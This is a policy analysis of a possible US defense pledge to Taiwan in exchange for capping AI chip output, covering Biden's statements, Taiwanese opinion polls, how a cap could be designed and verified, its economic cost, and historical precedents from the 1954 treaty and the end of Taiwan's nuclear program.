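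Biden was most explicit in a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS recorded on September 15, 2022, and broadcast on September 18 (Factba.se, 2022). Scott Pelley asked whether US forces would defend the island. "Yes, if in fact there was an unprecedented attack," Biden said. Pelley then asked whether, unlike in Ukraine, "U.S. men and women would defend Taiwan" against an invasion, and Biden said yes again. A White House official told the program afterward that US policy had not changed (CBS News, *Biden tells 60 Minutes U.S. troops would defend Taiwan*, 2022). China's foreign ministry said the remarks "severely violate" American policy (DW, *Biden: US forces would defend Taiwan if China invades*, 2022).

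In a *Time* interview published in June 2024, Biden moved partway back toward ambiguity. He said he was "not ruling out using U.S. military force" but distinguished between ground troops, air power and naval power, Nordot reported. He said that putting troops on the ground "would depend on the circumstances." Taiwan's foreign ministry still welcomed the interview as a reaffirmation of the American commitment, according to Taiwan News. But the interview gave anyone in Taipei who had relied on the 2022 promise of "men and women" reason to wonder whether it meant only ships and aircraft. The drafters of a written pledge would have to decide how precisely to specify the kind of force.

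### What Biden got wrong

In the first three statements, Biden said that the United States already had a commitment to defend Taiwan, which was false. The day after the Tokyo press conference, Stephen Wertheim of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in *The Troubling Repercussions of Biden's Taiwan Gaffes* (2022) that the formal commitment had ended with the alliance treaty. Biden's list for ABC grouped Taiwan with Japan, South Korea and the NATO members, which have defense treaties with the United States, although Taiwan has not had one for decades.

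On *60 Minutes*, Biden did not claim an existing commitment, but he departed from policy on independence. "Taiwan makes their own judgments about their independence," he said, adding that the United States was not encouraging independence and that "that's their decision." Washington's stated policy is to oppose unilateral changes to the status quo by either side. Even Haass and Sacks would withdraw the promise if Taipei declared independence. Biden's only condition was that the attack be "unprecedented." He may have meant "unprovoked," which would have excluded a war Taipei provoked, but he did not say so. Taken literally, he promised American troops and left the decision most likely to start a war to Taipei, which few supporters of clarity have asked for.

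### A slip, a new policy or a signal

Each repetition makes it less convincing to explain Biden's ABC remark as a slip, though that is the easiest explanation, since he was talking quickly about Afghanistan and ran several allies together. After his remarks in Tokyo, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Believe Biden When He Says America Will Defend Taiwan* (2022) argued that a gaffe is a sloppy answer given once, whereas Biden had used similar or identical language three times. It concluded that he believed the United States had made a commitment to defend Taiwan.

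Several senators treated the Tokyo answer as something close to a new policy. Wertheim quotes praise for it from Bob Menendez, the Democratic chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Republican Lindsey Graham. Republican Tom Cotton urged Biden to restate "our new policy of strategic clarity" in deliberate remarks "from a prepared text." Biden had four opportunities to follow up with a speech, an order or a bill, but used none of them.

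The third possibility is that the administration wanted the promise and the denial to work together. *The Risks of Ambiguity*, by James Lee, Ja Ian Chong and three colleagues for the Network for Strategic Analysis, describes Washington as refusing to change its declared policy while adjusting it informally, in part through "verbal assurances." In the model of Beijing's choice, the remark would raise q, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Americans would fight, and the denial would keep S, the value of waiting, from falling too far. This is a sensible way to run a policy of ambiguity, but there is little sign that anyone planned it. A planned signal would not need to misdescribe American law, and the mistake gave officials something to correct every time.

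Biden most likely intended to defend Taiwan and was wrong about whether the United States had promised to. His intention was compatible with the official clarifications, which said only that policy had not changed, because a policy of ambiguity leaves the president free to decide to fight. Nobody in the White House said that he would keep American forces out of a war. Beijing had good reason to give his intentions more weight than his staff's corrections, because he would be the one giving the order. But his intentions bound nobody else, and they stopped mattering when he left office in January 2025. Taipei would presumably want a pledge that lasted at least as long as the cap on its chips.

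### Effects on Beijing

China did not attack Taiwan, and its officials' language became harsher between August 2021 and May 2022. We can learn little about Biden's remarks from either fact. Chinese officials protest most American support for Taiwan in similar terms. When the State Department announced a $1.1 billion arms sale in September 2022, for example, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said it "severely jeopardizes China-US relations." If officials complain in much the same way about a routine arms sale and a presidential promise to go to war, their complaints are a poor measure of how alarmed Beijing is.

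Chinese military activity might be a better measure, but it was already increasing before Biden's remarks. The AP's *China vows no concessions on Taiwan after Biden comments* (2021) reported that China had been flying warplanes near the island and rehearsing beach landings by the time of the CNN town hall. The largest drills of the period followed House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022, between Biden's third and fourth statements. Nobody can separate the effect of Biden's words from the earlier trend and from Pelosi's visit, which was a much bigger provocation.

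Wertheim thought the remarks were dangerous, but he did not expect any one of them to have much effect, because Xi and Biden talked directly and the PLA already took American intervention seriously. He worried about their cumulative effect. Even if Chinese officials accepted every clarification, he argued, they might conclude that Washington would only become more determined to defend Taiwan, and that their existing threats no longer kept the island from drifting toward independence. They could then decide to act sooner. This is the fall in S that critics of a pledge fear, and it could take years to appear. The peace since 2022 is therefore some evidence against the idea that a few words will set off a war, but very little against Wertheim's slower mechanism.

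### Effects on Taiwanese opinion

Taiwan's government thanked Biden for a "rock solid" commitment after the ABC interview in August 2021, Taiwan News reported. Its foreign ministry used the same phrase after *60 Minutes*, according to Taiwan News (2022). Chieh Chung, a defense researcher at a think tank of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), told the Taipei Times (2022) that the United States "would definitely in some way intervene" in a full-scale invasion, but he worried that it might act too late and do too little because there was no defense treaty and China had nuclear weapons.

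Taiwanese confidence in American help fell sharply during the same period. *What Do The Taiwanese Think?* (Huang 2022) reports polls by the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation, where Huang is a research fellow. In 2020 and 2021, at least 60 percent of respondents thought the United States would intervene if China invaded. In April 2022, only 36.3 percent did, and 53.8 percent did not. By then, Biden had made two of his four statements. Huang attributes the drop to Ukraine, where the United States sent weapons but no troops, and concludes that Taiwanese people care more about what the United States does than about what its leaders say.

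That conclusion goes further than the polls allow, since confidence might have fallen even more without Biden's remarks. Cheng and Wang (2024), in *Strategic Clarity and Taiwanese Citizens' Confidence in the US Security Commitment*, tried to separate the two influences with a panel survey, which can track changes in individuals better than two unrelated polls because it questions the same people more than once. They found that Biden's pledges increased confidence in American protection, but overall confidence still declined between 2021 and 2022, mainly because supporters of independence became less confident. Cheng and Wang think these people feared that Russia's invasion would embolden China, and that the limits of American help to Ukraine made them less certain that Taiwan would get enough. But the study could not randomly assign which Taiwanese heard Biden, and people who already trusted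 Washington were probably more likely to believe him.

The American Portrait Survey, which Lee and his colleagues analyze, points the same way. Interviewers reached 1,234 adults by landline and mobile phone between November 15 and 20, 2022, with a margin of error of 2.79 percentage points. Asked what would make US intervention more likely, respondents gave these answers:

| American action | Share saying it raises the likelihood of intervention |
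|---|---|
| A public commitment by the president to defend Taiwan | 62% |
| Visits by high-level officials | 60.2% |
| Arms sales | 56.1% |

Yet only 34 percent agreed that the United States was a "credible" country, down from 45.3 percent in September 2021. Three of Biden's four statements fell between those two surveys. Trust also depended heavily on party, with 60.2 percent of supporters of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party considering the United States credible, against 17.9 percent of KMT supporters. Lee and his colleagues infer that the public pays attention to presidential assurances rather than to the denials that follow. The 62 percent figure does not establish this, because it concerns a public commitment in general, not one that the White House has just qualified.

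Critics of clarity also predict that a promise would make Taiwanese voters bolder about independence. The best direct test came before any of Biden's statements. *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity* (Johnston, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on random samples of the Taiwanese public. In November 2019, the researchers described a Chinese attack and randomly varied whether Taiwan had declared independence and whether the United States stayed neutral, hesitated or came to its defense. Respondents, who rated their willingness to fight on a 10-point scale, were more willing when American help was certain and less willing when Taiwan had declared independence first.

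In November 2020, Johnston and colleagues asked a similar sample about support for independence. The share who were very or somewhat likely to support it rose from about 39 percent when American help was uncertain to about 47 percent when it was certain. This is some evidence for the critics, but the reported figures measure support after China has used force, when a declaration could no longer provoke the attack. Voters might be more cautious in peacetime, when over 80 percent of them prefer some form of the status quo, according to Lee and his colleagues. The experiments also told people that American help was certain, whereas a real promise would leave some doubt. Johnston and colleagues conclude that clarity would deter China best if Washington committed itself credibly both to defending Taiwan and to preventing its formal independence. In his *60 Minutes* answer, Biden committed only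 to defending Taiwan.

Later research suggests that confidence in the US depends a good deal on who is president. Wang, Cheng and Hsiao, using panel data from Taiwan, found evidence that Trump's transactional foreign policy had increased doubts about American reliability. Wang (2025), in *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity*, drew on 20 years of Taiwanese surveys and concluded that ambiguity is still crucial to peace in the strait but needs adjusting as China becomes more aggressive. Wang does not think this requires choosing between ambiguity and clarity.

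### A promise that cost Taiwan nothing

Biden asked for nothing in return for his assurances, so Taipei could thank him for a "rock solid" commitment without deciding how much to believe him. A government that had to limit its most valuable industry in return would examine the same words much more carefully, and would probably refuse any promise that officials could qualify within hours.

The cap on AI chip output could also change how the Taiwanese public felt about the pledge. Wen-Chin Wu, a political scientist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, has surveyed Taiwanese views of national security over several years. According to APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, a summary of his talk at Stanford, debates about TSMC's investments have become closely tied to how people see the island's defense and vulnerability. Voters who regard the chip industry as part of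 their protection could feel less safe after a deal that limited it, even if they believed the pledge.

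## What a cap on AI chip output would ask of Taiwan

How much Taiwan would give up depends on the design of the cap. The most detailed published draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence. The draft makes a limit on chip production optional and leaves its size open.

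### What published plans propose

The draft mainly restricts AI training. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and keep every sizable cluster of AI chips in facilities open to inspectors. Factories would go on making AI chips, because people would still use existing models. Article VI sets out the rules for production:

- Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility.
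- A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.
- An Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, could limit total annual production. The limit should allow for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion" but prevent stockpiling by a country that might later quit.

Scher and colleagues propose banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. The most drastic proposal in circulation would dismantle the supply chain, including existing AI chips and the factories that make them, and have governments buy out the companies.

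Scher and colleagues also suggest that the coalition could attract reluctant countries with "benefits such as security." They do not specify these benefits or connect them to Taiwan, but the idea is close to offering a defense pledge in return for a cap.

### A freeze, a cut and a halt

A freeze would hold annual output at its present level, a cut would lower it, and a halt would end it. Chips stay in use for several years, so the effect on the world's stock of AI computing power is less obvious. Suppose that a chip lasts four years and that output has been growing by 57 percent a year. That is about the rate at which the company expects its AI accelerator revenue to grow between 2024 and 2029, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If this year's output is 1, the chips now in use add up to:

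1 + 1/1.57 + 1/1.57² + 1/1.57³ ≈ 2.3

If output were frozen at its current level, the stock of AI chips would grow from 2.3 to 4 years' worth of current output, an increase of about 74 percent. If output were cut by 50 percent, the stock would keep rising for two years, then fall to 2 years' worth, slightly below its present size. Only a complete halt in output would eliminate the stock, and that would take four years.

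The same arithmetic helps to interpret the draft's clause on replacement and "modest expansion." Keeping the stock at 2.3 would take 2.3 ÷ 4, or 58 percent, of this year's output. A limit that allowed only for replacing old chips would therefore cut output by about 42 percent, and "modest expansion" would reduce that cut somewhat. Computing power has probably grown faster than revenue, because each generation of chips does more work for the money, and if so the cut would be deeper. The clause could therefore require Taiwan to reduce output rather than hold it at its current level.

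### What to count

The simplest unit for a cap is the wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. But TSMC makes AI chips and other chips on the same production lines. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI accelerators and the general-purpose processors in data centers use the same kind of advanced technology, and that the company balances its wafer supply between them. It also moves production among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes. A limit on all advanced wafers would restrict phone chips too. To enforce a limit on AI wafers alone, inspectors would have to know which chips the factory was making on each wafer.

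Each wafer also yields more computing power as manufacturing processes improve. TSMC's next major process, A14, is due in volume production in 2028. Compared with 2-nanometer chips, A14 chips should fit nearly 20 percent more circuitry into the same area and run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power. Together, these gains could let a factory produce roughly a third more computing power from the same number of wafers.

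Counting finished chips would avoid confusing AI chips with phone chips, but companies could make each AI chip bigger. A modern accelerator combines several pieces of silicon in one package. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing one 14 times that area, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of its October 2026 earnings call. With the larger package, a quota of one million packages could cover almost three times as much silicon.

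A cap is meant to control computing power. Scher and colleagues measure this in H100-equivalents, although they apply the unit to data centers and do not specify one for the production limit. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The formula multiplies trillions of operations a second by the length of the numbers in bits, so an H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that did twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers would get the same score. A quota of one million H100-equivalents would cover one million H100s or 250,000 chips with four times the capacity.

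The H100-equivalent has weaknesses too. Its formula leaves out memory, so designers could make chips more useful for AI in ways that the cap would not count. There is also no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips. The draft gets around this for data centers by measuring the whole cluster, but a factory inspector cannot do that because the chips have not been connected yet. The most workable cap would probably set the quota in H100-equivalents, list the chip designs it covered, and use counts of wafers and packages as checks.

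### Where to count, and how to check

Production passes through a few bottlenecks. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI accelerators. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A packaging plant then joins the two. Packaging would be a convenient stage at which to count chips because the finished product is easy to recognize there. Packaging capacity is also scarce. Wei said in July that TSMC's was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

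However, Wei also welcomed rival packaging technology, and TSMC is building packaging plants in Arizona. If inspectors counted processors only at packaging plants in Taiwan, they would miss any that left the island unpackaged. Inspectors would need to start counting at fabrication and follow the chips from there.

Inspectors would account for chips much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. If a factory starts 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 accelerator chips, and 80 percent of the chips work, it should send 480,000 to packaging. If it told inspectors that only 70 percent worked, it could hide 60,000. Counting memory as well would make this harder. If each accelerator needed eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the hidden chips would require 480,000 stacks, and the memory makers' records should show where those went.

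Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of missile plants and could weigh or x-ray large vehicles as they left. They admit that chips are harder to inspect, since nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside. Inspectors would need to enter the factory and see its designs and the proportion of chips that work, which are among TSMC's most valuable secrets. The draft lists leaks of sensitive information among its own risks, and this risk would especially worry Taiwan if the inspectors included Chinese officials.

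TSMC already does some of the tracking. Wei said the company checks the locations, construction progress and server racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. A monitoring agency could build on those records but would also have to verify them independently.

### What a cap would cost Taiwan

TSMC does not publish an AI accelerator figure for 2026, so any estimate has to start from the previous year.

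1. In 2025, the company's revenue was $122 billion and accelerators were a "high-teens" percentage of it. At 18 percent, that is $22 billion.
2. In October 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by about 44 percent this year: 122 × 1.44 ≈ $176 billion.
3. For a low estimate, accelerator revenue grows by the forecast 57 percent: 22 × 1.57 ≈ $34.5 billion, or 20 percent of the total. Wei said in July that growth was running "stronger than what we said before," so the true figure is probably higher.
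4. The high estimate uses TSMC's high-performance computing division, which includes accelerators. It made up 58 percent of revenue in 2025, or $71 billion. The 2026 quarters come to about 22 + 26.5 + 32 + 36 ≈ $117 billion, if the division's share in the fourth quarter matches the 68 percent of the third. If accelerators accounted for the whole $46 billion increase, they would bring in 22 + 46 = $68 billion, or 39 percent of revenue. That is too high, because demand for other data center processors and networking chips has grown too.
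5. Without a cap, another year of 57 percent growth would take accelerator revenue in 2027 to $54 billion on the low estimate and $107 billion on the high one.

Taiwan's exports could exceed $900 billion this year, according to 何 (2026), in *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*. Its GDP was roughly $900 billion in 2025, and the government expects real growth of 13.28 percent in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026), so $1 trillion is a reasonable round figure for 2026 GDP. A company contributes to GDP only the value it adds to what it buys, and that value is mainly profits, wages and depreciation. TSMC's operating profit alone was 58.7 percent of revenue in the third quarter, so the table assumes that 80 percent of lost revenue is lost GDP. It also treats all the chips as Taiwanese exports, which slightly overstates the loss because TSMC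 also produces in Arizona.

| Cap, based on 2026 output | Revenue lost in 2027 | Share of GDP | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | $20–39 billion | 1.6–3.1% | 2.2–4.3% |
| 50% cut | $37–73 billion | 3.0–5.8% | 4.1–8.1% |
| Halt | $54–107 billion | 4.3–8.5% | 6.0–11.9% |

These losses are relative to what TSMC could expect to sell in 2027. Compared with its actual sales in 2026, a freeze would cost nothing and a 50 percent cut would cost $17 billion to $34 billion, or 1.4 to 2.7 percent of GDP. Taiwan could absorb a freeze without a recession, because the government forecasts 6.51 percent growth for 2027 and a freeze would take away a quarter to half of that. A 50 percent cut could take away nearly all of it. The gap would also widen each year as the forgone growth compounded.

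Higher prices could make the loss much smaller. The estimate assumes that the price of accelerators stays the same, but a cap would make them scarce. If TSMC halved its output and charged 60 percent more per chip, it would lose only 20 percent of its accelerator revenue, and if it doubled the price it would lose none. Wei told analysts in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much but that customers could not survive it. They might manage a smaller increase, since the chips' designers and the cloud companies would also charge more. Taiwan could also auction its production quota and keep part of the gain as public revenue. TSMC could sell some of the freed capacity to makers of other advanced chips, because it cannot currently meet demand.

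Losses at other Taiwanese companies would add to the total. In October 2026, Taiwan exported $31.2 billion of chips but $47.6 billion of computers, communications and audiovisual equipment, a category that includes AI servers. If half of that equipment depended on AI accelerators, a 50 percent cut would reduce Taiwan's total exports by about $12 billion a month, or 12 percent. GDP would fall by a much smaller percentage, because server assemblers buy most of what goes into their products. Investment would also fall, because a cap would remove the need for some of the 13 advanced fabrication and packaging plants that TSMC is building in Taiwan. The company plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment worldwide this year.

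Taiwan could probably afford a freeze on AI chip output, or even a moderate cut if prices rose. A halt would be a much larger request, and if it went on for long, it would be hard to compensate Taiwan for the factories and skills it lost.

### Whether chips protect Taiwan

Many Taiwanese would object that a cap could weaken the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips helps protect the island from attack. The journalist Craig Addison popularized the phrase in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

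The shield could work in two ways. China uses Taiwanese chips, so a war that stopped the factories would hurt its economy. In the model of Beijing's choice, this lowers W, the value of taking Taiwan. The United States and its allies also need the chips, which gives them a reason to fight and raises q, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Americans will intervene.

Taiwan's trade figures suggest that the American reason is now the stronger one. The United States bought 31.7 percent of Taiwan's exports in the first ten months of 2026, the highest share in 36 years, while the share going to China and Hong Kong fell to 23.8 percent, the lowest in 27 years. US export controls also keep many of the best AI chips out of China, so Beijing has less to lose if production stops. It might even see an advantage in a war that deprived American AI companies of their main supplier.

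None of this shows that the shield is a deterrent. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, and the decades of peace have other explanations, including China's earlier military weakness. American dependence on Taiwan's chips also doesn't guarantee American help, as President Trump's complaints about Taiwan's chip industry suggest. Dependence can also lead a country to look for another supplier. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona and is considering Texas.

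The dependence will last some years anyway. According to Wei, it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. The shield is probably one of several reasons for Washington to care about Taiwan, and a fairly weak reason for Beijing to hold back.

### What a cap would do to the shield

Capping output would make the remaining chips more valuable on average, but the world would still lose less if Taiwan fell. Suppose that the most valuable use of an AI chip is worth 100, the least valuable is worth 20, and the rest are spread evenly in between, for an average of 60. A 50 percent cut would eliminate the less valuable half. The remaining uses would average 80, but with half as many chips, the total value would fall from 60 to 40 per original chip. In this example, halving output reduces what the world stands to lose by a third rather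 than by half.

The cap would cover only AI accelerators, which bring in 20 to 39 percent of TSMC's revenue on the estimates above. The world would still depend on TSMC for phone processors and most other advanced chips. Even the AI part of Taiwan's silicon shield would keep its present strength under a freeze, but it would stop growing.

The location of spare capacity could matter more than total output. If the cap left factories in Arizona or South Korea partly idle, they could take over Taiwan's quota after an invasion, and the world would lose much less. Taiwan would therefore want the agreement to guarantee its share of production and limit new capacity elsewhere. The cap itself might discourage new capacity in Arizona. Wei said the schedule there depends on the market, so a company that could not sell more AI chips would have less reason to expand. But Washington would probably resist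 terms that kept it dependent on an island it might have to fight for, and the January 2026 trade deal between the two governments encourages production to move to the United States.

Governments would agree to a cap only if they were seriously worried about advanced AI, and a government worried about having too many AI chips would be less alarmed by the loss of the factories that make them. Under a halt, almost all of the protection Taiwan gets from making AI chips would disappear. This is a reason to leave semiconductors out of the defense pledge, since the cap would weaken any justification based on the importance of Taiwan's chips.

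### Binding Taiwan without recognizing it as a state

The draft agreement is open to states, but most governments, including the American one, do not recognize Taiwan as one. Scher and colleagues admit that this complicates their plan, and propose that Taiwan follow the model of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taiwan considers itself bound by the NPT's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear facilities through a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could similarly declare that it considers itself bound by the chip agreement and accept inspections under a similar arrangement.

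The government in Taipei signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations, so it is not quite right to describe Taiwan as adhering to the treaty without having signed it. Taipei lost the seat in 1971 but went on accepting inspections. This precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without recognizing it as a state, but not that Taiwan could enter a new security agreement on the same terms, since it joined the NPT while most governments that mattered still treated it as a state.

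The World Trade Organization is a better precedent for including Taiwan in an AI agreement. Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory," a category that does not require statehood. But the organization's rules already included this category, and China had joined a few weeks earlier. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to create a similar category.

The parties could not leave Taiwan outside the agreement and rely on its declaration alone. The draft presumes that parties will deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State." Taken literally, this would cut TSMC off from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs for its most advanced chips. Beijing could reply that Taiwan is inside a party state, China, but Taipei would never accept that. The agreement would need a clause giving Taiwan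 the same access as a party for as long as it complied.

Taiwan would also want a say in the quota. Under the draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so Washington and Beijing would together set the output of Taiwan's most important industry. Scher and colleagues allow the council to invite other parties to its discussions and expect it might admit countries with particular leverage over AI. Taiwan has more leverage over chip production than almost anyone, but a seat on the council would look like diplomatic recognition. In the agreement containing the defense pledge, Washington could instead promise not to approve any quota below a stated level without Taipei's consent. Because every council decision needs American agreement, this would give Taiwan an indirect veto over any quota below that level.

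Nuclear inspections have also done little economic harm to Taiwan, though Washington did press it to give up its weapons program. A chip cap would restrict the industry behind much of Taiwan's growth, so a presidential declaration would need domestic law behind it.

### TSMC, the government and the legislature

An international agreement binds governments, which then have to bind companies. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States applied to its chemical industry through a 1998 law. Taiwan would need a similar law to limit chip production and let inspectors into private factories. Its existing export controls could help, since most of the chips go abroad, but they were not designed to enforce a production quota.

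TSMC is a private company, although the government owns about 6 percent of it. Foreign investors hold most of the shares and would expect compensation for factories that a cap left idle. The company's present strategy is to expand. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, 张 reports. It might accept a cap that applied equally to its competitors and let it raise prices. It would fight one that covered only Taiwan and could respond by moving production to its plants in Arizona and Japan, so the cap would have to cover those plants too. The government would also need TSMC's active help, because outsiders could not easily check production figures without the company's engineers.

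President Lai Ching-te's government would negotiate, but the legislature would have to approve the result. Taiwan's constitution lets the legislature decide on treaties, and a 2015 law extends this power to international agreements, whatever their title, that directly affect people's rights or important economic interests. A chip cap would clearly qualify. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won only 51 of the 113 seats in 2024, and the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together can outvote it. They have done so, and the legislature passed the 2026 budget only in August, after a record delay, according to a headline beside Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026).

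KMT supporters trust the United States much less than DPP supporters do, so the KMT and its allies would be voting on a cap on chip output in return for a promise that many of their voters doubt. They could also accuse Lai of giving away the island's most valuable industry, and some DPP legislators might agree.

Parts of the deal could appeal to the KMT. It opposes declaring independence, so it would have little difficulty with a pledge that didn't cover a war following such a declaration. It also favors better relations with Beijing and might like an AI agreement that China had joined. The DPP would find the pledge more attractive than the KMT would, but the cap harder to accept. Lai would need at least six votes from outside his party, and he would probably have to show the legislature the text of the American pledge before it voted on the cap. The next legislative election is due in January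 2028, and a cap that lasted beyond it would need enough support in both main parties to survive a change of government.

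## Earlier exchanges of US promises for Taiwanese concessions

Taipei would judge a US defense pledge in return for a chip cap partly by how its earlier bargains with Washington turned out. In 1954 it got a defense treaty and agreed not to start a war with China on its own. In the 1970s, and again in 1988, it abandoned work on nuclear weapons under American pressure. In January 2026 it promised large investments in American chipmaking in return for lower tariffs. The 1954 bargain is the closest precedent because only it included a promise to defend the island. The nuclear and tariff bargains better show how Washington behaves when it wants to limit or move a Taiwanese technology.

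### The 1954 treaty and its restraint on Taipei

Chiang Kai-shek's government had lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and still intended to retake it. This made it a risky ally, because if the United States had promised to defend it unconditionally, Chiang could have attacked China, waited for the counterattack and called for American help. In 1953 his government agreed to consult the United States before any major offensive against the mainland, according to State Department records. When it sought a defense treaty, Washington asked for a veto over such offensives.

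The United States and Taiwan signed the Mutual Defense Treaty on December 2, 1954. Each agreed to treat an armed attack on the other's territory in the Western Pacific as a danger to itself and to respond in accordance with its constitutional processes. For Taiwan, the treaty covered the main island and the Pescadores, and the two governments could agree to add other territory. Taipei also gave the United States the right to station forces in and around the islands, according to Article 7 in the text published by the USC US-China Institute.

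The negotiators disagreed about which document should contain the restraint on Taipei. The Americans wanted a protocol formally attached to the treaty. Foreign Minister George Yeh objected in principle and suggested an exchange of notes instead. Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for the region, saw "not the slightest chance" of ratification without the restraint, according to a State Department record of the talks. The two sides put it in an exchange of notes, which President Eisenhower later sent to the Senate for information alongside the treaty.

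Dulles, in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, cabled the draft that both sides had accepted orally on November 19. It had two main terms:

- The use of force from territory that Taipei controlled "will be a matter of joint agreement," except for emergency action that was clearly self-defense.
- Without mutual agreement, neither side would remove jointly built forces from Taiwan and the Pescadores to a degree that would "substantially diminish the defensibility" of the islands.

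On paper, the first term also required Washington to get Taipei's agreement before using force from Taiwan. Dulles reported that the Chinese negotiators recognized this reciprocity, and he thought it should make them welcome publicity for the notes. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, he told Eisenhower more bluntly that the arrangement established the American interest in Taiwan without enabling the Nationalists "to involve us in a war with Communist China." He also made the second term sound stricter than it was, telling the president that Taipei would not move military equipment to the offshore islands without American agreement. The draft allowed Taipei to move some without that agreement, as long as Taiwan remained defensible.

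Taipei accepted military limits on more territory than the United States promised to defend. Chiang could not attack from the offshore islands near the Chinese coast without American agreement, but the United States had not promised to defend those islands. The Taiwan Relations Act also does not cover Kinmen and Matsu.

The notes set up no inspections. Washington could expect to notice preparations for an invasion because it had military personnel on the island and supplied many of the weapons. Small operations were harder to classify. When Yeh asked how the notes would affect his navy's interception of ships, Dulles answered that the circumstances varied too much for a blanket rule, according to McConaughy's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Dulles was mainly concerned about interceptions that seemed likely to provoke retaliation. On December 18, 16 days after the signing, Taiwanese bombers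 set fire to fortifications on two Communist-held islands, according to a chronology in Taiwan Today. It is unclear whether the raid required Washington's agreement or had it. The treaty did not take effect until March 1955, and Taipei could have called the raid self-defense in fighting already under way.

The main terms held for almost 25 years. Chiang never launched his invasion, but the notes may be only part of the reason, since he could hardly have carried one out without American help. The United States kept its side until it ended the treaty to recognize Beijing.

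The 1954 notes made the American promise safer to give by reducing the chance that the United States would have to fight. A chip cap would give Washington something it wanted in AI policy but leave the risk of war over Taiwan unchanged or raise it. The Senate would therefore probably also want a political restraint like the one in 1954, most likely a condition that Taiwan not declare independence. Taipei could then fairly point out that it was being asked for two concessions, when the political one was enough in 1954.

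### The end of Taiwan's nuclear weapons work

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and Chiang began a secret nuclear weapons program two years later, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly, without keeping a stockpile that others might discover. It bought a research reactor from Canada. The reactor's used fuel contained plutonium, but Taiwan also needed a reprocessing plant to extract it for a weapon. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

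*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) traces the American response through declassified cables. In September 1976, after learning that Taiwan was secretly trying to buy reprocessing technology, the State Department insisted that no reprocessing take place on the island. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, gave the American ambassador the assurances he wanted and repeated them in public. Within months, US officials learned that Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research was in touch with a Dutch firm about the same technology.

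American experts inspected the institute in January 1977. When they explained which research Washington no longer accepted, its leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes." Soon afterwards another inspector, probably from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported an exit port at the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover, so someone could have removed used fuel unnoticed. Nobody found proof that this had happened, but the Carter administration no longer trusted general promises. In March it told Taipei to:

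- place all its nuclear facilities and materials under its cooperation agreement with the United States;
- end all work that could lead to weapons-usable material, including enrichment and reprocessing;
- suspend the reactor and send its plutonium to the United States;
- avoid any other work that Washington, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

Chiang gave in the next month. Taiwan canceled its reprocessing deal, closed a laboratory that could handle small amounts of plutonium and stopped the reactor. Only a few people at the institute knew that "routine maintenance" was a cover story for the shutdown. American teams kept returning, and in the summer of 1978 they found signs of a secret uranium enrichment program at a military research institute. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries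 would tolerate," but then gave his most categorical promise yet that Taiwan had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

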